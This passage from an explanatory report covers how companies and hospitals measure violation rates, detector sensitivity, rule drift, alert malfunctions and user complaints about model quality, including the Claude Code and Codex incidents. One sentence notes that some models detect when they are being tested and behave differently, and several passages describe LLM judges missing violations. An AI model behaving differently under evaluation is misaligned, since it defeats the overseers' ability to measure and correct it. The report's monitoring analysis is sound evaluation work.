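The figure roughly tripled, and possible explanations include changes in what people post, how much the company removes and how reviewers label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes rises in several categories largely to the new training. The published figures don't show how much of the tripling came from users seeing more violent content.

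Meta said that the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose in the second quarter of 2025 because of better measurement, and that there was "no actual increase in views" (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025). To establish this, a company would have to measure the same views with both the old and the new method.

A falling rate needs the same scrutiny as a rising one. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published that March, said the next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. If the new method misses more nudity than the old one, part of the reported fall comes from the change in measurement.

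Outsiders can do little to check these figures. When YouTube launched its measure in 2021, the NZ Herald noted that it depends on the company's own rulings, so the rate could fall simply because YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations. Barnett reviewed the measure later that year and approved of the sampling, but he did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions, which has been the weakest part of Meta's figures.

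### Language models as detectors

Language models have made frequent measurement affordable. At Pinterest, a model takes the written policy and a post and returns a label with a short reason. Each label costs about 95% less than human review. On test posts labelled by policy experts, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of that of human reviewers. These are the company's own tests, but they are good evidence that a language model can match ordinary reviewers on single posts under a carefully written policy. Dobi and colleagues also found that sensitivity differed by more than ten percentage points between models, so switching models can change the measured rate even when the true rate of violations stays the same.

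Language-model judges do much worse on longer interactions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that carry out transactions for customers over several turns, and found that a judge detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that were present. If a judge had a sensitivity of 20% and raised no false alarms, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%. The paper presents such figures as rough illustrations because it measured sensitivity by kind of defect, not by turn. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, but with sensitivity this low, that result puts no useful limit on the true rate.

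These results are compatible because a violating image is usually recognisable on its own, whereas an agent's mistake may be visible only to someone who compares its eighth message with what the customer asked for in the second. A company should therefore measure its detector's sensitivity on the kind of output its system produces rather than rely on a published figure.

Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once is not enough either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the same estimates can be used for several models only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. An upgrade may break this assumption when the company most wants to compare the old chatbot with the new one. If the new model writes longer and more persuasive replies, the judge may miss more violations, making the upgrade look safer than it is.

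Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, describe software that takes a rulebook and reports how far a language model complies with each part of it. They accept a measure only if it stays stable when they change the judge and keep the judged model the same, since otherwise it is measuring the judge. They excluded one of their own measures because it failed this test. The test is worth copying, though it would not catch a blind spot that both judges share.

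When Pinterest's monitor raises an alarm, the company first runs the labelling again on the same posts. Experts then examine the violations that contribute most to the estimate, and the company accepts the rise as real only if they confirm those violations. Dobi and colleagues report that the false positives are usually borderline posts, and argue that an inflated figure therefore still reflects a worse experience for users. This seems reasonable for a feed of images, but it would not excuse an inflated figure that is supposed to measure compliance with a written rule.

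### What AI developers have published

Figures on chatbots in real use are scarcer than those on social media. The most informative come from OpenAI, which in June 2026 described a way to estimate violation rates before a model's release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another. It then calculates how often each kind of undesired behaviour occurs in the new replies. After release, the company measures the same rates in real traffic and compares the results with its estimates, as The Decoder explains.

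In a related study, OpenAI predicted how often various failures would occur in real use from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that outside researchers could also use. The most common failures it studied occurred about ten thousand times as often as the rarest. For 95% of the predictions, the actual rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the predicted rate. If the predicted rate was 0.1%, for example, the actual rate would usually be between about 0.01% and 1.1%.

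This is precise enough to tell a rare failure from a common one and to decide which to work on first. It can't serve as a baseline, because a rate could double or triple after launch and still match the prediction, so the baseline has to come from early measurements in real use. The method also rewrites only the last reply in a conversation shaped by an older model, so it could miss problems that a new model creates gradually over many turns. OpenAI used the same detectors for the predictions and for real traffic, which makes the comparison fair, but any violation the detectors cannot recognise would be missing from both.

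Its use of real conversations does address one problem with ordinary safety tests. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so violation rates in tests can differ from those in use.

### When the rules change

YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase in the violation rate as a result. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that after a policy change, the systems need time to learn to catch videos that newly count as violations. Part of such a rise may therefore be temporary.

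For AI models, the clearest recent example of a changing rulebook is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, says that models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, and the revision removed much of the detailed guidance on style. A detector that uses the document as its rulebook would have counted some badly formatted replies as violations in September but would accept the same replies in November. It may also become less consistent, because it is harder to decide whether a reply shows care than whether it follows a formatting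 rule.

When a company revises its rules, it can compare violation rates from before and after the change by scoring old outputs again under the new rules. For example, it could take random samples of replies from both periods and score each sample against both versions of the rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| September replies | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| November replies | 0.60% | 0.30% |

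If the company publishes each month's violation rate under the rules then in force, the rate falls from 0.40% to 0.30%, but only because the newer rules are more lenient. When the same version of the rules is applied to both months, the rate rises by half, whichever version is used.

A company can compare an old and a new detector in the same way if it has stored a random sample of past outputs. The comparison is best made before the switch, because the old version may no longer be available afterwards if the company rents its detector from another developer. Pinterest records which versions of the policy, the instructions and the model produced each label, uses a fixed version of the model where it can, and relabels past samples after a change in policy.

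If the wording of the rules changes often, a company can also freeze one version, along with the detector's instructions, and use it only to measure the trend. The monthly rates are then comparable, but they leave out any harm that nobody had thought of when the company wrote that version. To count those harms, the company has to measure a second violation rate against the current rules.

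## How does a fixed set of rules stop working?

A rule can stop working even if its wording never changes. Many systems contain no learned model, only instructions of the form "if this, then warn", and these depend on codes, lists and software that other people maintain. If a laboratory renames a test, a rule that checks for the old name may fail. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where a record system may contain hundreds of such rules and usually logs every alert.

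### Four failures at one hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts each fault had added or suppressed by fitting a trend to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for weekends, and comparing it with the actual counts.

| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Effect | How it came to light |
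|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing | A demonstration of the software |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers charted every alert |
| All alerts | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained at once |
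| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | A separate drug-classification service failed after a server restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

The amiodarone fault was hard to see because it developed slowly. The rule triggered an alert for a thyroid test once a patient had taken the drug for a year. Existing patients kept the old code in their records and still triggered the alert, while new patients would not have triggered it for a year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as existing patients stopped taking the drug and new ones replaced them. In February 2013 Adam Wright, who led the study, tried to demonstrate the alert to other researchers on test patients, and it did not appear. The team fixed it the next day. By then, about 29% of the alerts expected over the whole period had not appeared. The number of patients affected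 was smaller, since one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

The lead-test rule was the only one of the four that someone had edited. The manual change log had no entry for the rule since 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find the edit. The team found two new conditions, on sex and smoking status, with no values filled in. The software treated them as never satisfied, so the rule could not fire.

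The researchers then surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for hospital software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one such malfunction and 19 had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, each named by 18 officers. User reports had revealed faults at 24 sites, ongoing testing at nine, and reviews of performance reports at six. The survey suggests that the Boston hospital was not unusual, but officers who had a malfunction to describe were probably more likely to answer, so it isn't a reliable measure of how common the problem is across American hospitals.

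### Stale lists, shared lists and new guidance

A rule usually recognises drugs through a list of codes, called a value set. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 faults from 14 American sites. In one, a rule listed the existing brands of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that requires regular blood tests. When a new brand came on the market, nobody added it to the list, so doctors whose patients took it got no reminders about the tests.

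A hospital can avoid this by listing ingredients instead of products, but the list may then include products that don't belong. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which a tool ignored how patients take a drug. One alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. Varenicline tablets are one such drug, but in 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The alert's list of quitting drugs automatically included the spray, so smokers who used it no longer triggered the alert. The hospital found out because one of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

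In two more of the nine cases, alerts that should have fired were suppressed. One rule counted eye drops for glaucoma as a heart drug of the same class. A warning about duplicate blood thinners did not fire for patients who were getting one as a tablet and another by injection. The other six cases produced false positives. For example, one alert called for blood monitoring in patients using cyclosporine eye drops, which hardly enter the bloodstream, and a tool that set priorities for COVID-19 vaccination counted steroid injections into a joint as a cause of weakened immunity. Comments from annoyed users exposed three of the nine faults, all three of them false positives.

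Rules can also interfere with each other. In one of the 68 cases, an engineer repaired one rule by correcting a list that defined coronary artery disease, and this broke another rule that used the same list.

A fixed set of rules can stop working when hospital policy changes, even if the software still works as designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic that appeared when a patient's isolation precautions did not match a recorded infection. In April 2023 the number of these alerts rose sharply, until they made up almost 10% of all the alerts that staff dismissed. Technical staff found no error in the logic and no change to the software, but around the same time the clinic had stopped requiring masks everywhere and begun requiring them only around high-risk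 patients. Most of the dismissals came from one site, where many nurses were new and considered this kind of surveillance outside their job. The timing and the interviews suggest that the policy change triggered the rise, though the study did not test this separately.

### Firing rate and override rate

Hospitals can use two simple signals to find such faults. The firing rate is the number of alerts per day or week. The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss without taking the recommended action. The table shows a hypothetical alert that normally fires 200 times a week.

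| | Alerts per week | Dismissed | Acted on | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| The laboratory renames a test that the rule needs | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Half the patients move to a brand missing from the list | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| An upgrade adds 800 false alerts | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |
| Dismissals have crept up for a year | 200 | 170 | 30 | 85% |

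After the test is renamed, the firing rate drops to zero in a day. A drop like this usually comes from a changed code, a disabled rule or a broken connection, and its date helps to find out which. After the upgrade, the firing and override rates both jump suddenly, although doctors act on just as many alerts as before. In the last row, the firing rate is flat while the override rate climbs slowly from 60% to 85%. The rule is still running, so the patients, the guidance or the staff have probably changed. The missing brand is the most dangerous pattern for anyone who watches only overrides, because half the alerts have disappeared but the override rate is still 60%.

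A change in a rule's firing rate is not always a fault. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, charted how often 226 rules fired at a hospital in Oregon over five years. A physician picked out 21 charts that looked odd. Investigation confirmed four malfunctions, none of which analysts or users had noticed, and eight expected changes. The researchers could not explain the other nine. One malfunction affected a reminder to record the height of cancer patients, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses. The reminder stopped firing after the hospital discontinued the department named in the rule, which existed in the software mainly for scheduling and billing.

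Kassakian and colleagues also tried control charts on the 154 rules with a steady enough history. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 odd-looking rules in this group, but also 44 others. Nobody investigated those 44, so some may have been real faults, but a team that received all 62 alarms would have had a lot of work. Dividing the number of alerts by the number of eligible patients should remove some false alarms, and would have exposed the amiodarone fault sooner. But every rule defines eligibility differently, so someone has to work out the denominator for each one.

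Neither signal helps much when a rule was wrong from the start, which was the case for 37 of the 68 faults in the 2018 collection. The baseline for such a rule was already bad, so the rule hasn't degraded, and its firing rate may stay steady.

### Why a silent rule draws no complaints

After the upgrade in Boston, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed reminders to order a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Any doctor can see that these reminders are wrong, but when a reminder is missing, the screen looks ordinary. To notice the fault, the doctor would have to remember both that the rule exists and that this patient meets its conditions, which is what the alert is meant to make unnecessary.

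Wright and colleagues describe a hospital that relied on an outside service to judge whether scan orders were appropriate. A connection fault cut off the results for four days. Alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to zero, and no one complained. The hospital learned of the problem only because it automatically monitored how often alerts fired.

Of the 68 faults, 33 made a rule fire when it should not have and 18 stopped a rule from firing when it should have. The true share of missed alerts is probably higher, because users reported more than half of the faults and mostly notice false alerts. These counts are therefore poor evidence that false alerts are more common.

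Hospitals can check rules directly by keeping fictitious patients who ought to trigger each one and seeing whether they do. The Boston researchers recommend testing rules in the live system after any change to the rules and after major upgrades. Kassakian and colleagues object that hospitals change other parts of their record systems too often to retest every rule each time. An automatic daily test could solve this problem, but it has to imitate new patients. A test patient with amiodarone's old code on file would have kept triggering the alert for all three years. To catch the failure, the test would have needed to enter a new prescription each time and backdate it by a year.

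### What a high override rate means

If doctors dismiss nearly every alert from a rule, the rule may be bad, the doctors may have a good reason each time, or they may have stopped reading the alerts. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many useless ones, and it can make people miss the few that matter.

These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug recorded as the patient's allergen, and in 70% the patient had received the prescribed drug before, so many of the alerts were probably unnecessary. But if prescribers had been judging each alert on its merits, they should have overridden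 the unnecessary ones at a much higher rate than the rest. The override rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Even for potentially life-threatening reactions it was 98.5%. Physicians also told the researchers informally that they expect such alerts and select a meaningless reason to get past them. A bad rule seems to have produced alert fatigue.

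Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts. The upper figure seems too optimistic because it includes patients who received the drug only before their allergy was recorded, and that dose may have revealed the allergy in some of them. The 52% covers patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded, which is better evidence of tolerance, though not proof.

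Other overrides look like reasonable exceptions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. The most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would repeat the measurement. This is sensible after one high reading, although giving that reason does not prove that anyone took a second one.

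An average across many kinds of alert can hide both good and bad decisions. In a hospital study led by Karen Nanji, physicians overrode 73.3% of medication alerts, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. But for alerts that suggested a different drug because of a patient's kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate (*73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, Becker's Hospital Review).

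The override rate also depends on who sees the alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that emergency staff overrode 4% of one set of genetic warnings about painkillers, while rheumatologists overrode 57%. A change in the mix of users can therefore change the overall override rate, as it can a chatbot's violation rate.

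### Reviewing the cases

Someone therefore has to examine the alerts behind the rate. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues started with about 51 million alert events from the first half of 2023. Most were passive or never appeared on a screen, but about 1,500 different alerts interrupted the user. The team took the hospital alerts that users had overridden, excluded those on drug interactions and allergies, and ranked the rest in two ways. One ranking used only the number of alerts and how fast it was changing. The other first narrowed the data by hospital, department and type of user. Both showed the same trends, and the second also indicated where to ask questions.

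Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been stable, with an average override rate of 95%, and three had risen sharply. The team presented the top alerts to an existing panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff. For the eight stable alerts, the panel blamed regulatory requirements in four cases, poor design in three and overlapping workflows in one. For example, a doctor who opened the allergy list before the nurse or pharmacist had finished with it got an alert about work already under way. The panel did not recognise the isolation alert, so the team interviewed technical staff and clinicians about it, then recommended showing it only to infection-control administrators.

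This way of sorting through a very large number of alerts takes little effort, and other hospitals could probably copy it. But ranking alerts by overrides will not find a rule that has stopped producing alerts, and the study gives no figures on whether the redesign reduced overrides. The panel also relied on its members' experience and did not check individual patients' records.

In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) studied 120 alert rules at the hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's. Each rule had at least ten comments from users who had overridden its alerts. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. If an alert had fired against its own logic, the rule was broken. If it had followed its logic but missed something important in the record, such as the fact that the patient's cyclosporine was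 in eye drops, the rule could be improved. If neither was true, the rule was sound and the overrides had another cause, perhaps fatigue or a doctor's judgment about a particular patient.

The review found 62 broken rules, 13 that could be improved and 45 that were sound. One broken rule warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory returned a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning a damaged blood sample, instead of a number. Correcting it cut the alerts from 977 to 474 a week. The share of alerts that received comments did not indicate which rules were broken, so the reviewer had to read the comments themselves.

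The 62 broken rules were 22% of the active rules at the hospital group, whereas the firing charts in Oregon confirmed faults in fewer than 2%. The gap is partly due to a stricter standard, because Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken after a single wrong alert. But comments can also expose a rule that has been wrong since launch and fires at a steady rate, which a chart would miss. A rule that never fires gets no comments, so hospitals need both methods.

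## How much can user ratings and complaints reveal?

Comments from doctors and nurses exposed many broken alert rules in hospitals. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents get much more of the same kind of evidence from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, bug reports and complaints on social media. Complaints have several times led these companies to faults their own tests missed, though usually after weeks. But users can make similar complaints when a model works as well as before. Two incidents at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, are unusually well documented.

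### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The faults were in the systems that run the models, not in the models themselves.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | From September 4 | Worse answers, for some users several in a row |
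| A wrong setting corrupted the output | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug could hide the most probable next word | August 26 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | Erratic quality |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong.

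The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one of the likely words at random. Some steps used more precise numbers than others, so they could rank different words as most probable, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

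Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late that month. Complaints jumped on August 29, and the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change they had made that day. The routing error went unfixed for 30 days.

Anthropic's evaluations had not picked up the decline. The company blames this partly on noisy tests and partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes and still complete a task correctly. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live system, where they can catch routing errors. It also added a test for unexpected characters and began work on better tools for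 tracing complaints.

### Three product changes in 2026

The next incident affected Claude Code and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes to the software around the models.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
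| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers, because long delays made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but Anthropic had judged this acceptable in exchange for speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* is therefore not quite right about this first problem when it says that internal tests failed to catch any of the three. Users disagreed with Anthropic's judgment, and their complaints showed that the company had accepted too large a drop in intelligence. Notices explaining how to change the setting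 had little effect because most people kept the default.

The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour, by deleting old reasoning once. Instead, the software deleted old reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The company didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or its own staff's use. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Users had also complained that they were reaching their usage limits unusually fast, which the company now believes was a side effect of the same bug.

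The length instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, normally, 100 words in the final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and one drop among many comparisons could be due to chance, but a drop in both models makes that less likely.

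A small drop in performance is easy to miss. Suppose the old version of a model solves 70% of the 500 tasks in a coding test and the new version solves 67%. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so the drop could easily be noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, engineers would need results from about 3,800 tasks per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

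Anthropic says it began looking into reports in early March and had resolved all three issues by April 20. It has since promised to have more staff use the same version as customers, to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on a broad set of evaluations, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. InfoQ notes that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's initial response. It also cites a Reddit user who found the length instruction still in place after the company said it had removed it. That user's workaround reportedly improved the output. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the workaround addressed five problems at once and only one person judged the result.

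Stella Laurenzo's audit, which InfoQ also describes, is better evidence. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching problems before editing toward editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. A company could monitor such behaviour without ratings, for example by counting how many files an agent reads before each edit, although a change in the tasks people assign could also shift the count.

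### Why ratings miss a small fault

Ratings are a poor way to detect a fault that affects few requests, because the rest dilute it. In an invented example, users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the answers they rate, and a bug triples this to 6% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 2.032%. To compare two periods, a company needs roughly this many ratings in each:

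n = 7.84 × (p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the thumbs-down rates before and after the bug. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. This formula requires more data than the earlier one for labelled cases, mainly because it also treats the baseline as an estimate.

| Share of requests affected | Overall thumbs-down rate | Ratings needed in each period |
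|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.032% | about 3 million |
| 4% | 2.16% | about 125,000 |
| 16% | 2.64% | about 9,000 |
| 100% | 6% | about 370 |

If people rate one answer in 100, collecting three million ratings takes 300 million answers. Even 9,000 ratings take 900,000 answers, and Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests only in its worst hour. These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if nothing else changes the ratings. If the rate normally varies between 1.9% and 2.1% from week to week, for instance because students are on holiday, a rise to 2.032% can't be distinguished from that variation, however many ratings are collected. Ratings from the same person also tend to be alike, so a thousand ratings from 200 people provide less information than a thousand from different people. A company that checks its ratings every day also needs the stricter limits of a sequential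 test.

Sorting the ratings by server is much more effective than collecting more of them. The rate is 6% on the faulty servers and 2% on the others, so about 370 ratings from each group are enough to detect the difference. The faulty servers handle 0.8% of requests, so the company would need about 47,000 ratings overall to get 370 from them. If it doesn't know which servers to suspect and tests 100 groups, a Bonferroni correction raises the number needed from each group to only about 890. The company can make these comparisons only if it records which server, software version and settings produced each answer.

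Written complaints can be even more informative than ratings when they describe an unusual symptom. Suppose a company receives an average of one report a week of foreign characters in an English answer. If nothing has changed, the chance of receiving six or more in a week is about 0.06%, so six reports are stronger evidence than thousands of ratings. A general complaint such as "It got dumber" is much less useful, because people regularly say this about every model.

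The total number of complaints is hard to interpret. It rises when a product gains users, so the company should at least divide it by the number of active users. It also rises when a popular post about a supposed decline encourages others to look for one, and the complaints that follow are not independent evidence of a decline.

### Complaints without a clear fault

Some complaints come from chance alone. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are bad and each user asks 20 questions a week. The average user gets two bad answers, but about 4% of users get five or more. With a million users, about 43,000 people each week could reasonably think the model had got worse when it hadn't changed. People may also move on to harder tasks once a model has handled the easy ones, and so get more bad answers from the same model.

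In one case, complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had no single clear cause. Users began to report worse performance around the launch of a new model in September 2025, though neither the company's main product metrics nor its staff's own use showed any decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers investigated the reports full-time for a week. OpenAI moved its staff to the same setup as its customers and changed the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

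The engineers found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, but they found several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. They also looked at compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation when it runs out of space and continues from the summary. Accuracy fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users could therefore get worse results partly because they had changed how they worked.

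The investigation also missed a fault. From October 1, Codex had been removing settings that some programs need to find their software libraries, so those programs used slower ones without warning. Fitch, an outside developer, reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Fitch traced the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault slowed some work without making it wrong, so it would not explain most complaints about quality. But Tibo had reported that response times were improving overall, and an overall improvement can hide a severe slowdown for a small group with unusual setups. Failing to find a fault is therefore only moderate evidence that there isn't one.

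The complaints about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 also had mixed causes. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) called the model incredibly impressive but had not worked out how to use it for software engineering. Ronacher let it organise a programming project largely by itself for 35 hours, using about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and got nothing of value. This complaint was about how a new model behaves and doesn't show that the model had declined since its launch.

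Five days later OpenAI confirmed some faults. According to a Chinese news report, 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), the head of Codex said the team had removed badly configured servers that measurably lowered quality for a small part of traffic. It had also switched off an optional experiment that could make the model stop early or answer old messages, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some "skills", reusable instructions that people had written for earlier models, also ran too often with Astra or kept it from checking its work. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revise such instructions.

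Complaints continued after these repairs. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) repeated claims that OpenAI was sending many Chinese-language users to weaker models, but offered only users' own reports as evidence. It recommended a web page that tries to identify a model from patterns in the "random" numbers it picks. The idea is reasonable because models do show such patterns, but the page sets only three challenges, and a change in a model's instructions might also alter its answers.

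The Astra complaints should not be dismissed as imaginary, but the confirmed faults may not explain all of them. A thorough search of any large system will probably find some faults, whether or not they caused the complaints. A company can look for a link by checking whether the complaints came from the affected users, started when the fault did and stopped after the repair. Public incident records help outsiders check the dates. OpenAI opened one for its GPT-6.1 Sol model on October 27, 2026, titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026).

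### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

The best-known attempt to test such complaints dates from July 2023, when many users thought GPT-4 had got worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

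Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that these results did not show a loss of ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would go from a nearly perfect score to almost zero. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around the programs it wrote, and the test counted the code as broken because of them.

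The critics were right about both tests, but the change in behaviour still mattered. When the Stanford and Berkeley researchers repeated the first test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, about what guessing would give. They attributed the drop partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. When they removed the formatting marks, the June version's code did better than the March version's. A person could easily have removed the marks, but if a company's software ran GPT-4's code automatically, most of the programs would have failed.

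If a new version scores lower, a team can change the instructions and score it again. If a clearer request or a small correction to the format restores the old score, the model has probably kept its ability. Customers who cannot change their instructions are still worse off, so whether the system has degraded depends on how people use it.

### When the feedback itself gets worse

Even if ratings keep coming in, they can become less useful over time. The most basic problem is that few people rate anything, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 10% of answers are bad, and users rate 5% of the bad answers but only 0.5% of the good ones. About 53% of ratings will then be thumbs-down. If a new design makes the buttons easier to see and users rate 1% of the good answers, the thumbs-down share falls to 36%, even though the answers haven't changed.

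The company should therefore track both the ratings and the share of answers that receive one. It can also ask users to rate a random sample of answers and compare those ratings with the voluntary ones. Some users will ignore the request, so this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Agents that work unattended are a growing difficulty, because nobody may be watching when the quality drops. One commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that a mistake in automated work may not show until three tasks later.

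Unhappy users also leave, and then they stop rating answers. For example, a chatbot might have 900 casual users who give a thumbs-down to 1% of the answers they rate, and 100 programmers who do so for 11%. If everyone gives the same number of ratings, the overall rate is 2%. A fault then doubles the programmers' rate to 22%, which raises the overall rate to 3.1%. If 60 of the programmers give up and leave, the overall rate falls to 1.9%, slightly lower than before the fault.

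A company can notice this by following a fixed group of users from launch, counting how many are still active and asking those who leave why. Tibo describes a more elaborate version, in which the Codex team modelled hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product. The team looked for links with the model, software version, time of day, hardware and other features of each request. The results gave some support to the suspicion about older hardware, which separate evaluations had also raised. Retention is useful because it includes people who never rate anything. But people may leave because a competitor has launched something better, and people whose employer chose the product may be unable to leave.

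A change in the mix of raters can also shift the overall rate, just as a change in the mix of requests can shift a violation rate. To correct for this, the company can calculate separate rates for groups such as new and experienced users, then weight them by each group's share of ratings at launch.

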